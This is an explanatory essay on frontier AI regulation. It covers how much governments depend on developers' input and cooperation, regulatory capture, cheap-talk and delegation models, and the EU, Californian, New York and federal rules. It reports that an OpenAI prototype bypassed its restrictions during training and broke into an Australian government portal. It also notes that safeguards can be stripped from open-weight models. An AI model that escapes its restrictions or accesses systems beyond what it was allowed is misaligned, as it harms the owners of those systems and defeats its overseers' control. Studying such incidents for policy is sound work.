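# Can governments set AI safety rules without developers' input when they depend on developers' cooperation?

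## What does a government need from AI developers, and at what stage of making a rule?

Frontier AI regulation is law and policy meant to keep the most capable general-purpose AI models from causing serious harm, for instance by helping someone attack a computer network or build a biological weapon. Most of it is very recent. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the makers of such models, which took effect in August 2025, according to Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate too. The US federal government has mostly preferred voluntary arrangements. Tam's *United States* (November 2026), a lawyer's survey, lists several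 bipartisan bills with mandatory duties, none of which had become law.

A legislature can pass any of these laws on its own authority. Carrying them out is harder, because much of what officials need is inside the companies: the unreleased models, figures on their training, records of what went wrong, and the engineers who can change the models.

### The models and the terms

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) defines frontier AI as the largest general-purpose models yet, which may also pose risks to national security. Size here means training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Belfield's figure, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2. Training runs on that scale cost so much that Belfield expected regulators to deal with only five to ten companies. These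 companies are the frontier developers, though each law defines the group differently.

An evaluation tests what a model can do. Safety evaluations test for dangerous capabilities and check whether safeguards work, ideally before release (a "pre-deployment evaluation"). The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run these tests for their governments. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring users. They don't remove the underlying capability. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often keep "helpful-only" versions for their own staff, which comply with any request.

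Many frontier developers keep a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, on their own servers and sell access to the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can run, test or alter the model, including by removing its safeguards.

### Input and cooperation

The question of whether governments can set AI rules "without developers" combines two issues. The first is developer input, the evidence, advice, drafting and lobbying through which companies shape a rule's content. In a clear example from 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sent members of Congress a complete draft bill for regulating companies like itself. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises the bill's provisions as tests for serious risks, published safety plans, registered outside evaluators, and incident reports to the Department of Commerce.

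Once a rule exists, developers cooperate by opening models to testers, submitting reports, and changing or withdrawing products. Australia recently went without this cooperation. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model bypassed its restrictions during training and broke into a government health-statistics portal. OpenAI told the government in September, in a message to a generic inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Under a reporting law, OpenAI might have sent the message sooner and to a more suitable address, but someone there would still have had to notice the break-in and report it.

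Developers' input on a rule is separate from their cooperation in carrying it out. A government could draft its rule without advice from any company, then find that it can't enforce any of it without the companies' help. It could also let the industry write half the text and still find companies slow to comply. Deciding whether consultation is worth the risk of capture (the bending of rules towards the industry's interests) therefore doesn't change the government's need for cooperation.

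### Legal power and the capacity to use it

Cooperation matters so much because a government can have the legal right to do something without the practical means to do it. Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, a much-used essay in political sociology, distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of things rulers may do without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the territory. Mann's example of a ruler with much of the first and little of the second is the Red Queen, who can shout "off with his head" and have it done, but only if the person is nearby. Modern democracies are the opposite, "despotically weak" and "infrastructurally strong". They can tax income at source without anyone's consent, which no state could do before about 1850.

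Passing an AI law isn't an exercise of despotic power in Mann's sense, because a legislature bargains with many groups before it votes. His second concept, infrastructural power, is more useful here and is close to what people now call state capacity, which is a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions, as distinct from its legal power to make them.

Tax at source, though, works because employers withhold the tax. Infrastructural power may therefore consist largely of cooperation that a state has organised so well, over decades, that people no longer notice it. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018), a later article on the concept, likewise treats infrastructural power as reciprocal between the state and private firms. On that view, dependence on developers is normal. AI is unusual because its equivalents of the payroll form and the tax audit barely exist yet.

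Mann adds a qualification that may matter more, which is that the same democracies that are strong against individuals and weaker groups are "feeble in relation to dominant groups". He meant the capitalist class of the 1980s. It is debatable whether a handful of AI companies counts as a dominant group, but they are plainly in a stronger position than an ordinary taxpayer.

### Three kinds of rule and what the writer must know

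How much a government has to know in advance depends on the kind of rule it writes. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene.

A prescriptive rule intervenes when the firm acts, and fixes the equipment or steps it must use. (Coglianese and Lazer call such rules "technology-based". Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, use "prescriptive" more broadly, for fixed rules about means or results.) For cyberattacks, it might require every model to carry a filter that blocks requests for working attack code. To write that rule sensibly, an official has to know that such filters work on every company's models and will still work next year. Compliance is then fairly easy to check, because it only requires confirming that the filter is there.

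A performance-based rule sets the required result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. For example, it might prohibit any model from raising a novice's success rate in a standard set of simulated attacks by more than a certain percentage. Officials writing such a rule don't need to understand filters, but they do need a measure that tracks the real danger, a limit they can defend, and a way to run the test.

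A management-based rule intervenes at the planning stage by requiring each developer to write and follow its own plan for finding and containing cyber risk. For this kind of rule, the official needs only a general grasp of the aim and some idea of what a decent plan contains.

Coglianese and Lazer also say that prescriptive rules work where firms are similar and their technology is stable, and that performance rules work where the government can easily measure results. Where neither condition holds, they see a strong case for management-based rules, because these leave decisions to the people who know most. Coglianese and Crum place AI in this last category. They note that regulators can give a car's AI-assisted brakes the ordinary brake test, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for one uniform test.

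Part of their argument is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. They stress how varied AI is, from cancer screening to film recommendations, but frontier developers are few and build broadly similar things. Prescriptive rules fail for frontier models because the technology changes too fast. A performance rule may be more workable than they suggest, since a narrow danger such as cyberattack is easier to test for than "safety" in general.

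Under a management-based rule, a regulator needs a way to check what companies report. In one of Coglianese and Lazer's cases, American meat plants must identify their hazards, set limits at critical points and keep records. Government inspectors review the plan and the records, but they can also take samples of the meat, so they don't have to trust the paperwork. An AI regulator that can read a company's plan but can't test the model has only the paperwork. The choice of rule type therefore partly changes when a government depends on developers. A prescriptive rule needs a great deal of knowledge when it is drafted, much of it from developers, while a management-based rule needs less knowledge at that stage but far more cooperation afterwards.

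California chose the second course with SB 53, which trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, and leaves public bodies to verify the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends this as a way to generate evidence while the risks remain uncertain. According to the report, a year after passage California still has to settle which companies fall under the law, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how to sort the incident reports. This approach also means that developers keep supplying the content of the rules after the vote, because each company writes the plan that binds it.

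### One rule, five stages

A parliament could adopt a simple rule in an afternoon, such as one that bars developers from releasing a model that gives substantial help with a cyberattack unless the model has working safeguards. Making that rule work takes five further steps.

| Stage | The state alone can | The state can compel | Only the developer can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whom the rule covers | Draw a line by compute, revenue or spending | Registration; notice of large training runs | Count the compute in its own runs |
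| Setting the threshold | Choose how much harm is too much; test public models | Test results and documents | Open an unreleased model, or one without safeguards, to testers |
| Specifying the duty | Name the outcome it wants | A written plan; outside evaluation | Build safeguards that fit the model |
| Detecting a breach | Probe the released model; collect complaints | Incident reports; records | Read its own logs; watch models in internal use |
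| Securing a correction | Fine the company; ban sales; go to court | An order to fix or withdraw | Retrain the model; rework the filters; shut down its servers |

The "compel" column slightly overstates the government's power. A government that orders a developer to hand over test results gets the developer's own account of tests the developer ran.

A rule would most naturally cover models that can help with cyberattacks, but nobody knows which those are until after training, and sometimes not until after release. Governments therefore use training compute as a stand-in, as Belfield explains. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, half of GPT-4's total, is high-impact, and its maker must notify the Commission. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) quote this provision in *Position* and add that no method then existed to verify whether someone was training a large model.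 New York uses a revenue threshold of $500 million, with registration due by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). States already have ways to check revenue, but it is a worse guide to danger than compute, because a threshold based on revenue alone would miss a low-revenue company with a highly capable model.

Compute may also be becoming a less reliable guide to risk. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) says compute has helped regulators see where risk came from, and considers what they should do if capability starts to come from something other than ever-larger training runs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes regulating firms instead of models, which change with every update. Lawmakers can adopt any of these criteria without developers' input, but they risk covering the wrong models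 or firms.

**Threshold.** Defining "substantial help" takes both a political judgement and a technical one. The public should decide how much harm is intolerable, and no company has special standing on that question. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A legislature could halve or double those figures without asking an engineer, but turning them into a score on a test requires technical judgement. Reuel and colleagues reported in 2024 that many risks had no evaluation, and that nobody could be sure how much to trust the evaluations that existed.

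**Duty.** The word "working" makes the sample rule performance-based but leaves open whom the safeguard must work against. A filter that stops a bored teenager may not slow down a professional. Australia's plan mostly avoids such questions for now. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties, all for the company to carry out, including maintaining security controls, managing serious risks, allowing independent evaluation and reporting incidents rapidly. The government has not yet settled the parts that fall to it, such as thresholds and definitions.

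**Detection.** Anyone with an account can probe a released model, but outsiders can't check a company's in-house use of a model this way. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which oversight needs information that only oversight could compel. The sample rule also misses in-house use because it applies at release. It would not have covered the OpenAI model that got into the Australian portal, which was a prototype still in training.

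To correct a model, a government needs the developer's staff to retrain it or rebuild its filters, because a fine of any size leaves the model unchanged. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company at the law's revenue threshold. If the model's weights are already public, even the developer can't recall the copies.

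### Governments with developers at home and governments without

A state's power to compel AI developers depends a good deal on geography. The United States and China host frontier developers' offices, staff and many of their data centres, so a court order there reaches people who can carry it out. But a government may not use that power. In July 2026 the White House was reportedly close to a final, voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted that it remained unclear what counted as a frontier model and whether the framework was really voluntary.

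Australia and most EU states have no frontier developer to summon, but they control access to their customers. Australia's plan relies on that control. Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in the country. Earlier in the year, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had warned in a speech against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies", according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

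A government's leverage in threatening to close its market to developers depends largely on the size of that market. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, warns that overly strict British rules might deny citizens the technology's benefits without much reducing the risk worldwide, while doing nothing would leave them exposed and with few tools to defend themselves. It argues that a "Brussels Effect", in which companies follow EU rules everywhere because the EU market is too big to leave, is more likely than a London one. EU states without a developer of their own have pooled their market power through the AI Office, part of the European Commission, which supervises general-purpose models for the whole Union.

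## Why consult developers at all, and what does consulting them cost?

A government that can draft a rule without developers may still want to consult them. One example is the sample rule against releasing a model that gives substantial help with a cyberattack. The company that trained the model sees it before any outsider does, and its engineers know which safeguards failed in testing. But those engineers work for a company that would probably prefer a milder rule. Almost everyone in the debate over consultation accepts both facts, but they disagree about which should worry a lawmaker more.

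### The knowledge is in the firms

Rules written without developers can fail to cover the models they are meant to regulate. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, gives an example in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Lawmakers had set many of their thresholds, including those based on training compute, before developers found that training an existing model further to reason through problems could make it much more capable. Ball says many of the thresholds would have missed these reasoning models, even though the models were plainly at the frontier.

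A rule can also be unworkable. Ball lists safeguards for which only the developer can take primary responsibility, such as monitoring use for illicit requests and checking training data for security holes. Most of these require research and a share of a limited computing budget. An official who has never run an AI system can't easily tell a demanding requirement from an impossible one. If an impossible requirement becomes law, the regulator has to waive it or punish companies for failing to meet it.

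The reasoning-model example is weaker evidence for consultation than it seems, though. A company about to launch a new training method has good commercial reasons not to describe it to officials, let alone in a public consultation. The firms had the knowledge, but they might not have shared it if asked. Governments can also gain some of this knowledge without consultation, by hiring people who have worked at the firms. Ball, who is generally pessimistic about government, grants that the British and American institutes have by most accounts hired able experts.

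### What consultation gives away

The economist George Stigler made the classic case for being suspicious of industry's influence on regulation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). An industry's few members each have a lot of money at stake in the rules, so they organise, but the public mostly doesn't because its millions of members each have little at stake. Stigler concluded that industries tend to get the regulation they want, often rules that protect them from competitors.

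The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this to AI. It argues that because models are so complex, lawmakers must rely on industry experts, who can word the definitions so that the cost of compliance falls on other firms. The industry may have sincere allies in this. R Street borrows Bruce Yandle's "bootlegger and Baptist" theory, in which campaigners (the Baptists) make the moral case for a restriction and incumbents (the bootleggers) profit from it. It casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, without accusing them of bad faith.

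Consultation can also fail when companies submit more information than officials and other groups can handle. Wendy Wagner, a scholar of administrative law, called this "information capture" in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). American agencies have to consider the comments they receive, and a court may strike down a rule if they ignored a serious one. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to send a lot of technical material. Officials spend their time on it, while groups with small budgets can't keep up and drop out. This can happen without anyone lying or offering an official a job. A frontier developer could easily overwhelm a small office with test logs.

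Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, go further and treat the argument from developers' knowledge as one of the narratives that companies use to justify capture. These narratives include the claims that lawmakers misunderstand technology and that companies "are better placed to uncover problems". The remedies they favour include "appropriate separation between public and private interests", which comes from tobacco control, and binding rules for contact between government and industry. They accept that democratic regulators should attend to industry's concerns, but they count companies' involvement in writing rules as a mechanism of capture where no law provides for that involvement.

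This claim is often both self-serving and true. The tobacco comparison also has a limit. Health ministries wanted people to smoke less, and doctors outside the industry could show why, so governments lost little by limiting cigarette makers' involvement. AI regulators mostly want the product to remain available in a safer form, and the companies hold much of the evidence on how to make it safer.

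Ball agrees with Birhane and colleagues about much of the danger. He writes that capture needn't involve corruption and often grows out of ordinary contact in technical fields, where officials find it hard not to defer. But he and R Street conclude that private bodies should do more of the governing, while Birhane and colleagues want public bodies to keep their distance. Ball also points out that a regulator that shut out developers would still hear from other lobbies, including lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who all stand to lose business to AI.

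Nolan McCarty, a political scientist, takes a position between the two camps in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2013). In his account, a regulator learns about a policy's effects partly through its own work and partly from the firms. The more complex the subject, the more the regulator depends on the firms and the closer policy moves to what they want. The agency's own expertise reduces this effect. Capture is therefore a matter of degree, and the risk is high in frontier AI, where the products are very complex and the agencies very new. Excluding the developers wouldn't help much, because the agency would still lack expertise. McCarty's account suggests spending money on the agency instead.

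### How much an interested expert can tell a regulator

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from an expert who has an interest in the answer. Their model covers advice that takes no effort or money to give and that nobody can check, which economists call cheap talk.

Suppose a regulator must choose how strict to make a safeguard rule, on a scale from 0 (no restriction) to 1 (the strictest imaginable). One point on the scale is best for the public. The developer knows which point that is, but the regulator knows only that every point is equally likely. The regulator's loss is the square of the distance between the rule it adopts and the best one, so an error twice as large counts four times as much. The developer's loss is calculated the same way, but from an ideal rule that is laxer by a fixed amount, b, which both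 sides know. If the best strictness for the public is 0.70 and b is 0.05, the developer wants 0.65.

The developer can't just report the truth and be believed. If the regulator believed every number, a developer who knew the answer was 0.70 would say 0.65. The regulator, knowing b, would add 0.05 back. The developer would then say 0.60, and so on until the regulator could learn nothing from the numbers.

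Vague advice can still be credible when the developer wants laxer rules than the regulator does. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, an expert in this position reveals only which of several ranges contains the answer. Vagueness helps because it rules out small lies. The developer can only change the regulator's decision by a large amount, and a large change towards laxity usually goes further than even the developer wants.

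The ranges differ in width because a developer for whom the right answer is exactly on the border between two of them must be indifferent between naming the stricter range and naming the laxer one. The regulator responds to each report by choosing the midpoint of the named range, so the developer's ideal, which is b below the border, must be halfway between the two midpoints. The laxer range must therefore be 4b wider than the stricter one. Wolitzky (2024) derives this condition in *Lecture 4*.

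If the strictest range has width w, the next ones have widths w + 4b, w + 8b and so on. N ranges then cover Nw + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1, the length of the scale. Since w has to be greater than zero, N ranges fit only if

2N(N−1)b < 1.

For b = 0.05, three ranges fit (the left side is 0.6) and four don't (1.2). Starting from the strict end, the three ranges run from 1 to 0.87, from 0.87 to 0.53, and from 0.53 to 0. The regulator sets the rule at 0.93, 0.70 or 0.27, and its expected loss is about 0.016. Without advice, it would choose 0.5 and its expected loss would be 0.083, so advice from a mildly biased developer removes about four-fifths of the expected loss.

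The ranges are uneven. A developer who says that a model needs a very strict rule is speaking against its own interest, and its advice is fairly precise. Advice that a light rule will do is less precise, because it covers more than half the scale.

As b, the gap between what the developer and the regulator want, grows, the developer's advice can distinguish fewer ranges. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) show that at b = 0.1 only two ranges are left and the expected loss is 0.031. Once b reaches 0.25, the regulator learns nothing from the advice.

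Nobody has measured b for an AI company, and real rules don't lie on a single scale. The numbers are useful for comparing ways of using a developer's knowledge, but not for estimating the value of any actual consultation.

The model also implies that frank advice doesn't show that a consultation serves the public. Advice improves as the regulator's and developers' interests converge, regardless of whose interests change. A regulator that came to share the industry's aims would therefore get excellent advice, but the public would be worse off. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe something like this in Ireland, where technology companies brought well-paid jobs and exports, giving the state more and more reason to cater to them.

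### Letting the developer decide

The regulator could also let the developer choose the rule. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that a decision-maker does better delegating to a better-informed agent than asking its advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty.

In the example, a developer that is free to choose the rule always makes it too lax by b. The regulator's loss is then b², or 0.0025 when b is 0.05, which is less than a sixth of its loss under consultation. Letting the developer choose gives the smaller loss at every b for which advice is informative. With N ranges, the expected loss from advice is 1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3, and the second term alone is at least b² when N is two or more.

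The regulator can gain by giving up its power to correct the developer's bias, because that power leads the developer to give vague advice. If the bias is small and known, accepting it does less harm than relying on vague advice.

| Developer's bias (b) | Ranges that advice can separate | Expected loss with advice | Expected loss with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
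| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.090 |

In the last row, the developer is so biased that the regulator does better setting the rule at the middle of the scale without the developer's input. This is true once the bias, b, exceeds about 0.29.

The regulator could also run its own test. If the test is right on average and the regulator sets the rule at the test's result, the expected loss is the square of the test's typical error (its standard deviation). A typical error of 0.1 means a loss of 0.01, which is better than consulting the developer whose b is 0.05 but worse than delegating to that developer. The test beats delegation when its typical error is smaller than the developer's bias. A fairly crude test can therefore beat delegating to a company with a lot to gain from a lax rule, but the test must be precise if the company's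 interests are close to the public's.

In AI policy, consultation means a ministry asks companies how strict a safeguard standard should be, then writes the standard itself. The ministry should expect answers in rough categories, which are more reliable when they call for caution. Delegation means the law requires each company to write its own safety plan, as California's does. Regulators can also do their own testing through bodies like UK AISI and CAISI, which reduces the need for developers' input but not for their cooperation.

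### Why delegation looks better on paper

Dessein's result would be a strong argument for self-regulation if the model fitted AI closely. I doubt many legislators would accept the argument as it stands, and they would have some good reasons not to.

Under squared losses, a rule that is too lax by 0.05 is exactly as bad as one that is too strict by 0.05, which is hard to accept when the rule is meant to prevent deaths. Under delegation, every error makes the rule too lax, whereas a regulator with its own test errs in both directions and can lean towards caution.

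The model also holds the bias b fixed. A company racing its rivals may care little about a small restriction but a great deal about one that delays its best AI system. Its bias would then be largest where a strict rule matters most.

Whether to allow a model's release is a yes-or-no question, and for such questions delegation can have no advantage over advice. *Accept or Reject* finds that the two lead to the same outcome when the decision-maker has no information of its own. The expert recommends approving the good projects along with some bad ones, but not so many that approval stops being worthwhile on average. More bad projects get through when the expert is more biased.

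Governments usually want to delegate decisions but keep a veto. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically leaves the decision-maker worse off than delegating without one, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is presumably because an agent who expects a veto proposes what will pass rather than what it knows to be best. A legislature worried about catastrophes may reasonably think its conflict with developers is that extreme.

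A government might do better to hear from developers through an intermediary than to consult them directly or delegate decisions to them. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* models a minister who hears a junior official's advice through a senior official biased in the opposite direction. For some degrees of bias, the minister does better with this filtered advice than by delegating the decision. By analogy, a testing institute whose staff are more cautious than the minister could usefully relay developers' claims.

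### Rivals, proof, reputation and ignorance

In practice, regulators consult several companies, and Wolitzky shows how a regulator could exploit that. The regulator asks two experts who both know the answer, and if their reports differ, it adopts a rule that both would hate. Neither expert gains by lying if the other is honest, so both can tell the truth. But this requires the experts to know the same facts, and one developer knows little about the internals of another's models. The regulator would also have to adopt an extreme rule whenever the experts disagreed, which would be hard to defend in court. And companies can agree beforehand on what to say, though this would probably be harder for a developer of open-weight models and one that keeps its weights private than for two companies with the same business.

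How far a regulator can trust developers' answers also depends on the question. Wolitzky describes a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. The seller can credibly say which is better because it doesn't care which one sells, and in their example the chance of a sale rises from one-half to two-thirds. A regulator could ask developers which of two hazards is worse, instead of how strict the rule should be. Wolitzky warns that such honesty may be fragile, since a slight private preference could decide the answer. For example, a developer might rank first whichever hazard is cheaper to fix.

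Cheap talk also assumes that nobody can check a claim. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with an approach that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, in which experts can withhold evidence but can't fake it, so silence becomes suspicious. Suppose every developer has a score from an agreed safety test and can choose whether to show it. The developer with the best score shows it. The regulator then assumes the silent ones scored worse, so the developer with the next best score gains by showing it too. This continues until only the developer with the worst score has nothing to gain.

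This would solve much of the problem if the regulator knew what evidence existed. But a developer can always say it never ran the test, and then its failure to report a result proves little. A rule that requires the test removes that excuse, though someone still has to check that the score is real. Wagner's problem also applies here, because a company can disclose everything in a form nobody has time to read.

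Developers and regulators also deal with each other for years. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Wojciech Olszewski in which the expert wants to look honest, and reveals everything if that wish is strong enough. If the expert also cares about the decision, asking for more information can give the expert a reason to lie. With only five to ten frontier developers, a regulator could compare each company's past claims with later test results. This would help least with rare disasters, because there may be no later result to compare. A company might also use its good reputation to mislead the regulator on the one decision that matters most to it.

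The assumption that developers know how strict the rules should be may be the one that fits AI worst. Ball writes that researchers don't fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. Governments that consult developers about strictness may therefore get a biased guess.

A company's incentives also change when it doesn't already know the answer. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, Pei (2015) studied an expert who must first pay to learn the answer, and found that the expert passes on everything they learn. A company has little reason to pay for findings that it would then conceal. The problem is instead that the company chooses what to investigate, and if it never studies a question, a regulator has no document to request.

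In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert with the power to decide learns what is best for itself and does it. An expert who can only advise knows that the decision-maker will discount advice based on such research, so in some settings it studies what is useful to both. This weakens the case for delegating decisions to developers. It also suggests that a regulator may learn more from a consultation if it announces in advance what evidence would change its mind, such as a controlled trial of how much a model helps novice attackers, than if it asks companies for their views.

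## How much have developers shaped the AI safety rules that exist?

Frontier AI rules have rarely been made the way economists model the process, with a regulator listening to the developer and then writing the rule alone. In Brussels, independent experts wrote the text and companies argued with them over it for eight months. California's legislature passed a strict bill that the governor vetoed, and New York's passed one that the governor insisted on weakening. In Washington, a company's chief executive drafted a safety pledge that the president signed days later.

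### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act sets out the duties of companies that make general-purpose AI models in broad terms, and a separate Code of Practice explains how they can meet them. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs to draft the code, mostly academics and researchers at institutes, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly a thousand people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part from autumn 2024. The chairs published three drafts, took comments on them, and finished the code in July 2025, two months after the Act's deadline.

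Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying in Brussels, objected to this as privileged access. The arrangement stems partly from the Act itself, which legislators passed before drafting of the Code began. The Act lets the AI Office invite providers to help draw up the Code, while campaigners, academics and other companies "may support the process".

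Birhane and colleagues say the process diluted the Code at each stage, until protections for human rights were optional. The third draft did move risks such as large-scale discrimination from the list that every signatory must assess to a list of risks to consider. But the safety and security chapter still required signatories to assess four risks: cyberattack, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also kept outside evaluation, with exceptions. It's hard to say whose arguments led to the shorter list, because companies wanted one and so did some safety researchers who thought the Code should focus on catastrophes.

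By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply to Meta anyway, and a company that doesn't sign has to show that it meets them another way. Meta's refusal didn't give it a veto over the rules. The prospect of refusals may still have influenced the drafts, because a code that nobody signed would have been little use to the Commission.

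### California, New York and Illinois

California's first attempt was much stricter than the law it has now. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, from 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Wiener made several of the changes Anthropic asked for, including dropping a planned state agency for frontier models and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying it selected models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were.

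Newsom then turned to a group of academics led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. According to Ziosi, their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* first outlined the "trust but verify" approach on which Wiener built SB 53. The new bill dropped the shutdown requirement and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. A requirement to hire outside auditors from 2030 was also removed before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

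Developers' influence on SB 53 was mostly indirect. The academics who wrote the report had their own reasons for caution, mainly that nobody yet knew which safeguards worked. But Newsom's veto, which most of the large developers had lobbied for, had also shown them roughly what he would accept.

The people who write these rules are also a small group. Cuéllar now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report about implementing SB 53, has joined OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law. Marta Ziosi, who co-wrote the report, was a vice-chair of the EU Code. The moves to companies came after the work on the Carnegie report, so they don't show that any company dictated any of it. Still, people who expect to work in the industry may be less willing to recommend measures that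 companies strongly oppose, and a rule requiring them to disclose later jobs wouldn't reveal that reluctance.

New York gives the clearest before-and-after comparison because its legislature had passed a complete bill before the governor sought changes. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after the sponsors agreed to amendments. The amendments removed the prohibition, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, replaced a threshold based on spending on computing power with one based on revenue, and brought much of the wording into line with California's SB 53. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting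 incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days, and gained an office to oversee developers. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Technology companies and investors had lobbied Hochul for months. Birhane and colleagues describe a political fund that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it picked Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target. Hochul could also fairly say that matching rules in two large states would be easier to comply with and enforce than different ones. But developers wanted the rules to match California's, so her reason is difficult to separate from theirs.

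Illinois also modelled its SB 315 on SB 53 but added mandatory safety audits, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The audit requirement that Wiener's bill had lost in California became law in another state a year later. California has since moved back towards it, with new laws in autumn 2026 that set up a process for validating AI auditors. A concession to developers in one legislature may therefore not last long if other legislatures can take up the issue.

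The contest can also continue after a law has passed. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, a broader law, targeted AI used in decisions such as hiring rather than frontier models. xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it, and the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to the privacy group EPIC, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The same month, the CCIA, a technology trade association, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a wide-ranging AI law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that he signed it anyway.

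### The June 2026 executive order

At the federal level, the bargaining over how long the government gets early access to AI models is unusually visible. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their most powerful models before release. Officials were worried about Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had held back because it was so good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. The first draft provided for up to 90 days of access, and companies asked for 14. The signed order allows up to 30, according to TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order*.

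The companies therefore got about four-fifths of the reduction they wanted (60 days out of 76). Their success was smaller than that if officials asked for 90 days expecting to settle for fewer, and larger if the companies cared most about keeping the scheme voluntary, because a developer that can decline to take part loses little by agreeing to a longer period.

The order nearly failed at a late stage, when the White House seemed ready to publish it but abruptly pulled back. TAG24, citing Politico and others, reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump, phoned the president to warn that the order would slow American companies in their race with China. White House staff had believed that Sacks supported it. He wasn't formally speaking for a developer, but he made an argument that developers often make. A consultation record would omit his phone call, though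 it would include the companies' request for 14 days.

### The White House Accord

Industry wrote the first draft of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, got the idea at a state dinner for China's president, where he sat next to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported the story. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft to other executives. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. All of these accounts rest on unnamed sources, and Meta declined to comment.

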